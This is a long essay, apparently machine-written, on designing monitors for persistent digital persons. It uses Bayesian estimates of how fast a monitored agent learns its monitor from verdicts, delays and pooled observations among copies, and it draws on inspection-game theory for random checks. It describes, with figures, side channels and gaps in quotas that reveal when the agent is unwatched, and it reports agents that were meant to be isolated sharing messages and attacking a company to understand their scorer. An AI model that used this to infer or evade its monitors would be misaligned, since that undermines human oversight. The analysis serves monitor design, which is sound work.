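# Monitoring long-lived digital persons who learn how they are monitored

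## The problem: monitoring a mind that remembers for years

A digital person is a mind that runs on computers, keeps its memories over a long time and has a plausible claim to moral status, meaning that its interests count for its own sake. If digital persons come to hold jobs and move money, somebody will want to check their work, as auditors and tax inspectors do for humans. A monitor is the person or program that does this checking. It reviews an agent's outputs and actions, and can flag them, block them or penalise the agent for them. Over years in a job, a digital person sees which acts drew a response, remembers them, and can work out how the monitor decides. A monitor that works well in its first month may therefore be much less effective by its fifth year, even though nobody has changed it.

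There is no agreed test for which systems would count as digital persons. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses five visible traits: consistent goals over time, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system need not show all five, and Shiller leaves open whether it has any experiences. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from John Rawls's political philosophy and instead require two capacities, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They argue that these capacities do not require sentience (experiences that feel good or bad). A system must persist to have them, because a person exercises them over a whole life. An AI process that runs for a few minutes might feel something, but it is much less clear that it could be a person.

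Persistence both helps and hinders monitoring. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that blame, punishment, promises and contracts all presuppose somebody who stays the same over time. Deterrence does too, because a monitor can deter only an agent who will still be there when the penalty arrives. But that agent can also remember what the monitor did last time.

A digital person might manage orders for a fabrication plant, a factory that makes parts to customers' specifications. The manager accepts or declines orders, moves delivery dates, picks suppliers, approves payments and releases designs to the machines. Every act goes through a monitor, which sees 1,000 acts a day, 365,000 a year and 3.65 million in ten years. Nearly all of them are routine and innocent, but a few kinds could do harm, such as making a part that the customer has no licence to own, or paying a supplier who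 does not exist. The designer of the monitor does not know whether the manager is honest and has to plan for both cases.

This monitor reads the manager's orders, payments and messages, but not the manager's thoughts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists four things that a monitor of an AI system can watch: its inputs, its outputs, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and its internal processing. It also warns that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision, and that a system may learn to obscure its reasoning if training puts pressure on it. Monitoring a digital person also raises the question of whether to read private thoughts. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023)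 holds that regulators may sometimes have to do so, for instance where a mind could create other conscious beings within itself and abuse them. The case for reading a manager's thoughts at an order desk is much weaker.

### How monitors are tested, and against whom

The closest existing practice comes from AI control, a field that designs safeguards meant to hold even when the AI system is trying to defeat them. Researchers test these safeguards in control evaluations. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, an outline of research plans from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how a red team, which plays the attacker, uses stand-in AI systems in a mock environment to simulate what an untrustworthy model would do. The tests are meant to provide evidence that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it were scheming to, and AISI wants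 them repeated regularly.

People who use this method usually assume that the red team settles on a strategy and carries it through. They also assume that the deployment has a set list of tasks and an end, after which nobody on the attacking side remembers it. These assumptions are reasonable in a young field because they make results easy to repeat and compare, but the calculated results depend heavily on them.

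Suppose a monitor catches a harmful act one time in five. An opponent who repeats the act at the same odds has about an 11 percent chance (0.8<sup>10</sup>) of escaping detection in all ten of ten attempts, and about one chance in 800 in thirty, so repetition favours the monitor. Now suppose, again with invented figures, that each attempt teaches the opponent enough to halve the risk of the next one, from 20 percent to 10, then 5, and so on. The opponent's chance of never being caught settles near 65 percent, however many attempts follow. After two attempts, the chance of having escaped both times is 64 percent without learning and 72 percent with it, so a short test would struggle to tell the two cases apart. An attacker who knows the monitor does better than such tests suggest, and AISI published a case study in November 2026 on how the choice of attack policy can make evaluations of monitors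 misleading.

Computer scientists distinguish between two kinds of adversary. A fixed adversary, called "oblivious" in textbooks, settles its whole plan before it sees any response. An adaptive adversary chooses each act based on all the responses so far. "Adversary" here describes the worst case and implies nothing about anyone's character.

*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026), a paper on verifying programs that use chance, shows the gap with a toy example from computer memory. A small, fast store called the cache holds one of two pages of data. When a request comes for the other page, the program counts a miss, fetches that page, and flips a coin to decide which of the two to keep. An adversary who must choose all *n* requests in advance has only a 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> probability of making every one a miss, which for twenty requests is about one in a million. An adversary who can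 see which page the cache holds can make every request miss by always asking for the other page, even though the program is the same.

*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) discusses another example, a search tree that stays shallow because the program gives each item a random priority. The number of steps in a search then grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. An adaptive adversary can delete and reinsert an item until it gets the priority the adversary wants. Doing this for every item turns the tree into a plain list, where a search may have to go through every item. Random draws protect the program only if the adversary cannot see the result and ask for another draw.

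The manager at the plant falls somewhere between the fixed adversary and these all-seeing ones. The manager can't see the monitor's settings but can see its responses, such as an order put on hold, a payment that clears at once, or an auditor who rings two days later. Leakage is what these responses reveal about the monitor's hidden workings. A probe is an act done at least partly to learn how the monitor responds. Probes are hard to recognise, since an odd order may just as well come from a mistake or an odd customer. Even an entirely honest manager who never probes will soon notice if large orders always wait until Thursday.

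### What a long life adds

The more acts a digital person performs, the more likely it is that a rare gap in the monitor will affect at least one of them. Suppose a gap affects one act in a million. A trial of 1,000 acts has about one chance in a thousand of encountering it. Over 3.65 million acts, the gap should appear three or four times, and the probability that it appears at least once is about 97 percent. Even a careful and honest trial is therefore a poor guide to gaps this rare.

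Observations accumulate in the same way. If the monitor wrongly holds one innocent act in a thousand, the manager sees one false alarm a day, or some 3,650 in ten years. Each is tied to a particular order with a known size, customer and date. A short deployment would produce only a handful, too few to show much of a pattern.

Meanwhile, both the agent and its monitor change. Casper and colleagues note that an agent that retains information between sessions may no longer behave as it did when it was approved, and they conclude that approval cannot be a single decision. They want checks for such drift that don't rely on the agent's own reports. They also cite work by the US standards body NIST for the point that defences that held against the attacks in a test can fail against new ones. The monitor changes as reviewers leave, software is updated, and the plant takes on products the original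 rules didn't cover. Some of these changes help the designer, because knowledge of an old monitor becomes outdated.

Correcting a digital person creates a subtler problem, because the person learns from each reprimand both that an act was wrong and that the monitor detected it. Casper and colleagues warn that training an AI system on a monitor's verdicts risks making the monitor less reliable. Learning from reprimands carries a similar risk, although it happens through experience rather than training. A monitor that never reacted would avoid this problem but protect nobody.

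### What is peculiar to digital persons

Long-serving human employees learn their auditors' habits too. Digital persons differ from them in several ways that bear on how fast this happens.

The first is copying. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) lists quick and exact reproduction among the most basic features of software. If the plant's owner runs 100 copies of the manager at 100 sites, together they perform 100,000 acts a day and in 36.5 days accumulate as many observations as one manager would in ten years. This holds only if the copies can share what they have seen and their monitors are alike, so a designer has to consider both. Copying also complicates penalties. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances may share responsibility, much as a person is responsible today for what he did last year. It is far from obvious how widely responsibility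 should be shared when one copy in a hundred misbehaves.

Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, one calendar day holds about 2.7 years of subjective time. This speed matters less at the plant, where customers still place orders at their own pace, so the manager gets more time to think about each observation but no extra observations. Where the work happens entirely inside computers, the observations speed up too. A designer who wants to know how much less effective a monitor has become should therefore count acts and responses rather than months.

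Digital minds need not age biologically, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that digital error correction could preserve the information in a mind without loss for extremely long periods. Turnover gives human workplaces a good deal of protection, because a clerk who has learned every habit of the auditors eventually retires. At the plant, the auditors would retire first. But a long life is not guaranteed, since Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead to "obsolete" minds being erased and replaced by newer ones on the same hardware, which could make many digital lives very short. That would reduce the monitoring problem but create a much worse moral problem.

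Finally, an operator can save the state of a digital mind and restore it later, which has no human counterpart. Casper and colleagues already advise developers of present-day agents to build memory checkpoints that allow such a rollback. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that often reset minds to a well-tested state or, where the work needs long context, have other systems with less context supervise and re-test them. A reset would erase what the manager has learned about the monitor, along with years of acquaintances, skills and plans. That is a grave thing to do to someone with moral status just to keep a monitor unfamiliar. Monitors can also return to an earlier state, after a crash or by design. Bostrom and Shulman, for example, imagine an inspector who forgets each inspection after reporting on it. If only the monitor goes back, the manager may already know the version he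 or she faces.

### Where the evidence has to come from

No present AI system has lived for years as a continuous person. Shiller calls digital minds largely hypothetical for now, but estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that today's agents have the capacities that personhood requires. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that a current system's identity is confined to a single chat session, and that a real digital agent would need a memory that carries beliefs and intentions from one session to the next. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, a persona that stays consistent between instances does not amount to the persistent identity that accountability requires.

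A log in *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread among AI agents, gives a sense of how far current agents are from a mind that remembers for years. An agent starts up with an empty memory, retrieves its stored files and writes to another agent, "I don't have continuity between sessions except through these files." What a model writes about itself is weak evidence about any inner life, but the tool calls in the log support this statement about its memory.

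The evidence on monitoring a digital person comes from mathematical theory, which applies to any learner who fits its assumptions, and from analogy with people and firms under ongoing inspection. The analogy probably underestimates how quickly a digital person would learn how they are monitored, since no human could pool memories with a hundred copies of themselves or think for a subjective year overnight.

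Designers have three main ways to slow the learning: randomisation, secrecy and rotation. With randomisation, the monitor inspects acts at random, with set probabilities, so a person who knows the odds still cannot tell whether the next act will be inspected. Secrecy hides part of how the monitor works from the person it watches, but only until the monitor's responses reveal that part. Rotation replaces the monitor, or its secret part, ideally before the person has learned the old one.

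## Estimating how fast a monitored mind can learn its monitor

How much randomisation, secrecy or rotation a monitor needs depends on how fast the person would learn it without them. A designer can estimate this before deploying the monitor by listing what the person can observe, remember and share, then calculating how strong each observation is as evidence. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes will come from the list. Overlooking one item can lead the designer to estimate a month when the person needs only an hour.

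### What the person can observe and remember

The monitor's verdicts are an obvious source of information for the manager, including its decisions to let orders and payments through. A bare yes or no splits the monitors the manager considers possible into only two groups, those that would have held the order and those that would have released it. A notice naming which of fifty rules the order broke can split them into dozens. Reasons therefore leak much more information than verdicts, but a reason is also what an honest manager most needs.

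Penalties usually reveal less about the monitor per act, since they come late and may cover many acts at once. If the owner makes a deduction at the end of the quarter for "irregular payments", the manager has to guess which payments caused it, although the size of the deduction still shows how seriously the owner takes the offence.

Delays can reveal inspections, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a reviewer spends twenty minutes on each order he opens, while unopened orders clear at once. The manager can then tell which orders were inspected, even when the reviewer found nothing. The designer can prevent this by making every order wait twenty minutes, but that slows the whole plant.

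The manager may also hear about other people's cases. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study credit applicants who try to work out a lender's secret rule from what happened to people they know. In 2018 a campaign called OpenSCHUFA tried to work out the scoring formula of the German credit agency Schufa. According to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, more than 3,000 people donated their credit reports, and journalists analysed about 2,000 of them. They found people who had poor ratings even though Schufa held no negative information about them, and a case where two versions of the score differed by up to 10 percent. The journalists did not come close to recovering the formula, and they stressed that their sample was not representative. Outsiders often have skewed samples. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes earlier work in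 which people see only the cases of others like themselves, so some groups understand the rule better than others and get fairer results.

Publishing a monitor's code reveals the most about it, because the monitored person can read the rules instead of having to infer them. Schufa disclosed its scoring formula in March 2026. The German article *SCHUFA-Geheimnis gelüftet* ("Schufa's secret revealed") describes a score from 100 to 999 points that people can recalculate themselves from twelve criteria, such as the age of their oldest bank contract. But a published rule may not be the whole monitor. Banks still add their own rules and data, and in September ntv's *Bericht* (2026) relayed findings that Schufa works with scores that consumers cannot see. A designer who publishes part of a monitor should assume that the person can still learn the rest.

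A rule-maker can also announce a set of possible rules and privately choose one of them, as in Hikri and Rosenfeld's *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026). An employer might announce that the interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, so a candidate who wants to be sure of passing has to prepare for both. For any given rule, a larger set discourages more people from gaming it, but deserving people must also do more to be safe, because they have to satisfy every rule in the set. Hikri and Rosenfeld conclude that it is generally best to disclose some information but not all. Their model covers only one round, however, and a manager who stays for years will see which of the announced rules the monitor applies.

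To estimate how often the monitor flags a certain kind of order, the manager needs to remember only how many such orders there were and how many were flagged. Deleting the old order files would not slow this down if the manager remembers the two counts. Detailed records matter only for finer patterns, such as whether the monitor is stricter with large orders from new customers.

### How much one observation is worth

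The standard model of learning from evidence is Bayesian updating. The learner starts with odds between two explanations and multiplies them after each observation by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose the manager knows that the monitor is either lenient, flagging a certain kind of act 5 percent of the time, or strict, flagging it 10 percent of the time. The manager starts with even odds, and the monitor is in fact lenient. Since a lenient monitor is half as likely to flag an act, each flag halves the odds that the monitor is lenient. Each act that passes multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. A pass is weak evidence, but the lenient monitor passes an average of nineteen acts for every one it flags.

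Statisticians take logarithms of these ratios so that they can add the evidence up. The average evidence gained per observation, when one explanation is true, is the relative entropy of that explanation from its rival (also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence). In this example it is

0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) ≈ 0.0167 nats,

where a nat is the unit of evidence that goes with natural logarithms. Odds of 100 to 1 require ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so the manager needs about 276 observations. If all of the manager's 1,000 daily acts are of this kind, that takes under seven hours. If only twenty a day are, it takes two weeks.

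The 276 is an average, and some managers will need fewer acts. A run of 86 acts without a flag would be enough, and that happens about one time in eighty. The figure depends heavily on how different the two monitors are. Telling a 5 percent flag rate from a 6 percent one takes about 4,900 acts. Complete blind spots, which worry the designer most, are much easier to find. If the monitor never flags a kind of act that the manager thought it might flag 10 percent of the time, 44 acts are enough to reach 100 to 1. General theorems also limit how many answers a secret test can safely give, but this simple calculation is enough for a first estimate.

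The same calculation shows how much delays can reveal. Suppose the lenient monitor opens one order in five, the strict one opens two in five, and each flags a quarter of the orders it opens. The flag rates are still 5 and 10 percent. But if delays let the manager see every inspection, each order now gives the manager about 0.09 nats of evidence, and the manager needs only about 50 orders, or little more than an hour's work. The verdicts add no information because both monitors flag the same share of what they open, so hiding every verdict but leaving the delays in place would not slow the manager's learning.

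### What hiding verdicts costs

Suppose there are no telltale delays, and the designer lets the manager see the outcome of only one act in a hundred, chosen at random. Collecting 276 outcomes then takes about 27,600 acts, or 28 days. The time is similar, about 30 days, if the manager instead sees one flag in a hundred and knows that the monitor files the others silently.

Many verdicts can't stay hidden, though. If the monitor blocks a payment, the supplier will eventually ask why it hasn't arrived. To keep a flag secret, the monitor usually has to let the act go ahead and raise the matter later, which is acceptable for a suspicious invoice but not for a dangerous part.

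Hidden verdicts also weaken deterrence. A manager tempted to divert a payment will consider how likely a penalty is. If the flag rate is 5 percent but the manager sees only one flag in 100, the manager would estimate the risk from experience at one in 2,000. The owner can announce the true rate, but the manager then has to trust the owner.

An honest manager is also worse off when nobody mentions mistakes, because one who has misread a licensing rule may repeat the error for weeks. Ghalme and colleagues estimated a related harm using some 20,000 loan records from Prosper, an American lending site with a social network among its users. They took a scoring rule built to withstand gaming by people who know it, and simulated applicants who had to infer the rule from other people's outcomes. Secrecy reduced the rule's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few cases, and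 by about 4 points even when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few cases, about half of the deserving ones were refused loans they would have got under an open rule. One simulated applicant qualified on her true details, but because nearly all her contacts had been refused, she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was turned down.

The lender's accuracy suffers because it no longer knows what applicants believe, and so can't predict how they will behave. Ghalme and colleagues show that the usual guarantees hold again if the lender can anticipate those beliefs, and that in some cases secrecy reduces errors. The comparison with the plant is loose, since the plant's owner cares less about average accuracy than about a few rare and harmful acts. But it suggests that an owner who hides verdicts should expect honest managers to start behaving oddly, and should be slow to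 treat odd behaviour as a sign of guilt.

### Copies that share what they see

A hundred copies who pool their observations complete the 27,600 acts in under seven hours, which cancels the entire delay the designer gained by hiding 99 of every 100 verdicts.

How fast the copies learn depends heavily on what they share. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) models agents who each receive private evidence about the same unknown fact every period and act on their current beliefs. If they pool their evidence, their learning speed is proportional to the size of the group, but if they see only one another's actions, it stays below a fixed limit however large the group is. When the evidence is normally distributed, four agents who pool it learn faster in the long run than any number who only watch each other.

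This happens because the agents influence one another. Once they agree on an action, each agent's choice mostly reflects the consensus, so watching that choice adds little information. Harel and colleagues find that a wrong consensus can last a long time even when every agent's private evidence points the other way.

If the limit of four applied at the plant, 100 copies who saw only each other's decisions would need about a week at best, while copies who pooled their records would need seven hours. The week is a rough estimate. The limit would be a different number for flags, which are yes-or-no events and don't follow a normal distribution, and the agents in the model neither plan ahead nor probe. Still, a designer who wants to slow the copies down should focus more on whether they can exchange records of the monitor's responses than on whether they can see each other's work.

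Keeping copies apart may be difficult. METR, an outside evaluation group, investigated one security incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that AI agents meant to be isolated from each other had shared messages, and that their attack on another company seemed driven mainly by a wish to understand their scorer. Separation is also a serious thing to impose on persons, who may have many reasons to talk that have nothing to do with the monitor. The cautious estimate assumes that the copies pool everything they learn.

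### Where the estimate can mislead

The calculation assumes that the manager is considering the true monitor as a possibility. Suppose the real flag rate is 7 percent, but the manager has considered only 5 and 10 percent. The evidence will slowly favour 5 percent, which fits slightly better. After about 2,600 acts, the manager will typically be 100-to-1 confident in that wrong rate, and more observations will only increase that confidence.

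Considering more possibilities takes surprisingly few extra acts. If the manager starts with a million equally plausible monitors, and each wrong one is as easy to rule out as the strict monitor was, the number of acts needed rises from 276 to about 1,100. In practice it will be somewhat higher, because a few wrong guesses out of a million will fit by luck. The hard part is thinking of the right possibility. An unusual design may therefore delay the manager, but it would be unwise to count on a long delay against somebody who has years to think.

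It is also uncertain whether a digital person would update like a Bayesian. Today's language models offer limited evidence. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) concludes that they roughly do so in simple cases, and that poor starting assumptions may explain their worse performance in complex ones. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models sequences of 100 flips from coins that land heads 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models adjusted too little and the larger ones often became overconfident. In another test, the models had to infer a film viewer's type and then predict that viewer's rating of a new film. Larger models got better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. A manager with the same weakness might identify the monitor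 correctly and still misjudge what it would do next.

A designer shouldn't rely on such weaknesses. Samanta and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which were far behind the best systems of 2026, and none had years of experience to draw on. On average, no learner with the same starting assumptions can learn more from the observations than a perfect Bayesian, so the calculation remains a sensible worst case.

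Counting acts also ignores their consequences for the person. Most of the manager's observations come from innocent orders, where a flag means a delay and perhaps a phone call. Probing with a harmful act risks far worse consequences. At a 5 percent flag rate, 276 harmful acts would bring about fourteen flags, and the chance of completing them all without a flag is less than one in a million. If the first flag leads to an investigation that ends the probing, the manager gets through twenty acts on average, which provide only a third of a nat of information. Penalties therefore slow this kind of learning a great deal, unless the manager can learn the same thing from innocent acts, which is possible if the monitor treats a mistyped licence number exactly as it treats a forged one.

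The observations also have to be separate pieces of evidence. A monitor with fixed rules returns the same result for the same order every time, so 276 repeats of one order count as a single observation. At a plant with a few regular customers who always order the same parts, learning may be much slower than you would estimate from the daily number of acts.

The estimate must also allow for changes to the monitor. If the owner resets the flag rate every month, a manager who needs 28 days to learn it has only a couple of days to use that knowledge, while 100 copies who pool their observations have almost the whole month. If the changes follow a pattern, the manager can learn that too, as drivers in Rajasthan learned where to expect police checkpoints. The designer should redo the estimate whenever the monitor, the mix of work or the number of copies changes, and should assume that the manager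 has kept a tally since the first day on the job.

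## Choosing inspections at random, and which acts to check every time

A manager who has counted inspections since the first day will eventually know how often the monitor inspects, but a designer can choose a rate that deters even someone who knows it. Game theorists have studied how to do this since the 1960s, at first for arms control treaties. In their model, the inspection game, an inspector wants an inspectee to keep the rules but has to spend resources on each inspection. The inspectee has promised to keep the rules but may gain by breaking them.

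### The rate that deters

Suppose that a violation gains the manager *g* if nobody inspects the act and costs the manager *L* if somebody does, while an honest act brings neither. If the monitor inspects with probability *p*, a violation is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average. This is zero or less when

*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. With a gain of 1,000 and the same loss, it is 1,000/1,019, or about 98 percent. At the threshold, the manager has no reason to prefer either course, so a sensible designer would choose a rate slightly above it.

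The loss can be the job itself instead of a fine. Suppose the job is worth one unit a year to the manager, and the owner dismisses managers caught cheating. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a gain for each year of waiting. At a discount factor of 0.95, the future years of the job are worth 0.95 + 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 0.95<sup>3</sup> and so on, which adds up to 19. A 5 percent inspection rate would then deter a theft worth a whole year in the job. A more patient manager, with a discount factor of 0.99, has 99 units to lose, so a 1 percent rate is enough. A long life helps the manager learn how the monitor works, but it also lowers the inspection rate needed to deter theft, provided the manager expects to keep the job.

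The inspection rate largely determines how much reviewer time the monitoring takes. If an inspection takes twenty minutes, inspecting 5 percent of the manager's 1,000 daily acts takes about 17 hours, which two or three reviewers could handle. Inspecting 98 percent would take about 327 hours and require about forty reviewers. The owner will therefore want different rates for different kinds of act, with high rates only where a violation would be very tempting.

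### Why the inspector should announce the rate

A known inspection rate still deters because each act gets its own random draw, and knowing the rate doesn't reveal the result of the next draw. *Statistical Constraints* (2014), a paper on scheduling software, calls such a plan "memoryless" because the chance of an inspection doesn't depend on how many came before. Its example has five inspectors and an average of one visit every five days. The software rejects any plan in which the gaps between visits fail a statistical test for memorylessness. A monitor that can draw separately for each act doesn't need this test, and discarding draws that look uneven would make the rest slightly easier to predict.

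The inspector can do even better by announcing the inspection rate and being bound by it. Suppose first that neither side can make binding promises. If the manager always complies, the inspector saves money by not inspecting, but then the manager does better by cheating, so the inspector starts inspecting again. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that, oddly, each player's probabilities then depend entirely on the other player's payoffs. The inspector inspects just often enough to make the manager indifferent between cheating and complying, and the manager cheats just often enough to make inspections worth their cost. If an inspection costs 1 and catching a violation is worth 50 to the owner, the manager cheats in 2 percent of acts. Doubling the manager's loss from 19 to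 38 cuts the inspection rate from 5 percent to 2.6 percent, but the manager still cheats in 2 percent of acts.

Tsebelis (1989) drew this conclusion about crime and punishment in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*. He argued that people who expect otherwise commit the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" of treating a rational opponent as a force of nature. But the result depends on the inspector's payoffs. In the version in *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), the inspector keeps the fines, so larger fines make inspecting more profitable, which reduces violations.

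The same problem arises in training AI systems. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models one system that solves problems and another that audits the answers. Stronger penalties discourage bad answers, which leaves the auditor with less incentive to audit. In the basic model, the equilibrium share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards. To address this, the paper adds a third program that keeps adjusting both systems' rewards. In programming tests with a small language model, this reduced made-up answers by up to 52 percent. These systems respond to rewards through training and need not reason about them, so they are comparable to a digital person only in the incentives they face.

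The inspector can solve the problem more directly by committing to the odds of an inspection. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, noticed that the inspector can announce these odds in advance, but the inspectee can't announce plans to cheat because it has already promised to comply. The inspector can then use a device that decides with known odds whether to inspect, which von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes as a "roulette wheel". If the odds are at the threshold or just above it, the inspectee complies. With this commitment, a larger penalty lets the inspector inspect less without causing more violations.

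The hard part is continuing to inspect at the chosen rate. At 5 percent, the plant's owner pays for 18,250 inspections a year, and if the policy works, none of them will catch a cheat, so somebody will propose cutting them. A manager who keeps a tally would notice the cut within weeks, and the new rate would deter cheating only if it were still above the threshold. The owner should therefore make the draws and the budget hard to change, for example by giving an outside auditor control of both under a long contract. The manager may also want proof that the draws were fair.

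### A person who counts the visits

A fixed number of inspections creates a different problem, because the person can count them. Dresher studied this problem for RAND, an American research institute, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). In his model, the inspector may examine only a set number of items or events, such as suspicious earth tremors under a nuclear test ban. The inspected party knows that number and sees each inspection as it happens.

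Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the inspectee can break the rules at most once. The inspector gets +1 for catching a violation, −1 if a violation goes uncaught, and 0 if there is none. The inspectee's payoffs are the reverse. If the inspection is available in the last period, the inspector will certainly use it, so the inspectee complies and the inspector gets 0. If the inspector has already used it, the inspectee violates without risk and the inspector gets −1. The inspector's payoffs in the first period are therefore as follows.

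| | Inspectee violates now | Inspectee waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect now | +1 | −1 |
| Save the inspection | −1 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability of inspecting in the first period. The inspector's expected payoff is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 if the inspectee violates now, and −*p* if the inspectee waits. The inspector does best by making these equal, so that the inspectee gains nothing by choosing one over the other. Setting 2*p* − 1 = −*p* gives *p* = 1/3 and an expected payoff of −1/3 for the inspector.

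With three periods, violating at once still gives 2*p* − 1. If the inspectee waits, an inspection now again leads to −1, while saving it leads to the two-period game, worth −1/3. The equation is

2*p* − 1 = −*p* − (1 − *p*)/3,

which gives *p* = 1/4 and a value of −1/2. In general, one inspection over *n* periods gives a first-period probability of 1/(*n* + 1) and a value of −(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). For a day of 1,000 acts this is about −0.998, so a single inspection that the manager can see is nearly worthless.

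Dresher's inspectee breaks the rules at most once in the version worked out here. The recursive model that von Stengel solved allows several violations with different rewards, and it ends when the inspector catches one. It is recursive because the payoffs in each period include the values of the shorter games that may follow, just as the three-period game above uses the value of the two-period one. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the last theft is worth the most because it completes a bomb. The inspector usually doesn't know how many thefts have already succeeded, and one would expect the right inspection rate to depend on that. But von Stengel proved that it doesn't if each penalty is proportional to the reward for that violation. With *n* periods and *m* inspections left, the probability of inspecting now is

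*p* = *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)/*s*(*n*, *m*), where *s*(*n*, *m*) = Σ<sub>*i*=0..*m*</sub> C(*n*, *i*) *b*<sup>*m*−*i*</sup>.

Here *b* is the penalty divided by the reward, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. With three inspections for ten periods and a penalty equal to the reward, the monitor should inspect the first period with probability 46/176, or about 26 percent. The penalty must be proportional to the size of the theft, because if small and large thefts carry the same penalty, the best inspection rate depends on past thefts that the inspector never saw.

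He also worked out how much commitment helps when the inspectee can count the inspections. In the earlier case of two periods and one inspection, suppose that the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 1/2 from a detected one, since even a detected violation means that the regime has failed. Without commitment, the inspectee violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. If the inspector commits to inspecting in the first period with the same probability as before, 1/3, the inspectee complies as long as the inspection remains, and the expected loss falls to 1/3. The remaining loss comes entirely from cases where the inspector uses the inspection in the first period and leaves the second unguarded.

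The best time to inspect can be very different if the inspectee continues after being caught. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis imagine a firm with twenty truckloads of toxic waste and twenty days to dispose of them. Each day it can dispose of one load legally at a cost of 1/2 or dump it in the river for free, but dumping costs it 1 if the inspector is watching. An inspector with only one inspection should use it on the first day with probability 1/2. On average, the inspection will be used up after two days, leaving the firm about eighteen days to dump without risk. Saving the inspection wouldn't help, because it can catch only one truckload whenever it is used.

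The plant's owner should avoid quotas that the manager can see. If the monitor makes exactly fifty inspections a day and the manager sees the fiftieth at three o'clock, inspections no longer deter the manager for the rest of the day. If each act instead has a separate 5 percent chance of being inspected, the monitor still makes fifty inspections a day on average, but the number will range from about 36 to 64 on most days. The owner then needs enough reviewers for the busy days, or must let some inspections wait until the next morning without letting the manager see the queue. One of the extensions von Stengel proposes for treaties is similar, with the two sides agreeing on an overall frequency of inspection and a public randomising device.

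### Random checks and regular ones

Inspections on a fixed schedule are still useful for some purposes. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) model a regulator who inspects a firm both to keep it working hard and to learn how good its products are. If effort is the main concern, random inspections at a constant rate are cheapest. If the regulator mainly wants information, a fixed schedule is better, because a random visit may come too soon after the last one to reveal much. When both matter, the best policy leaves each firm uninspected for a period after an inspection, then returns to random visits. The paper cites restaurant hygiene inspections as a typical example of random visits, and certain checks on American aircraft, made every 400 to 600 flight hours, as an example of a fixed schedule.

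A holiday is safe in this model because quality changes slowly, so neglect during the holiday may still show at the next inspection. A diverted payment may leave no such trace. At the plant, regular reviews suit things that last, such as stock levels and the state of the machines, while individual orders and payments call for random checks. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) shows that regular inspections can also work well when the inspectee reports lapses voluntarily. An owner who wants honest managers to report their own mistakes may therefore not always need surprise inspections.

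Inspections on fixed dates give those being inspected a chance to prepare. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outside reviews of AI companies, warns that a company that knows the date can tidy its documents or influence what its staff do. It notes that unannounced visits are standard in nuclear safeguards and in the oversight of food and drug makers, and suggests combining them with regular reviews. Field studies have measured how people respond once they learn an inspection schedule.

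An owner with many copies of the manager must also decide whether to inspect every site lightly or a few thoroughly. Kolokoltsov and colleagues report an earlier result for two inspectees, in which the best choice depends on how the chance of detection grows with effort. If an inspector can find most problems in the first hour, they should divide their time evenly between the two sites. If a short inspection reveals almost nothing, as with a forgery that shows up only after a full day of tracing records, they should pick one site at random and spend all their time there.

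### Where the calculation can fail

The deterrence threshold is only as accurate as the estimates of gain and loss used to calculate it. Even a very high inspection rate may not deter a manager who expects to be erased or retired next month, because that manager has little left to lose. The threshold can also be much higher when copies care about one another's gains. Suppose a violation gives each of a hundred copies a gain of 1, while only one copy risks a loss of 19. The threshold is 5 percent if that copy counts only its own gain, but 84 percent if it counts every copy's gain equally.

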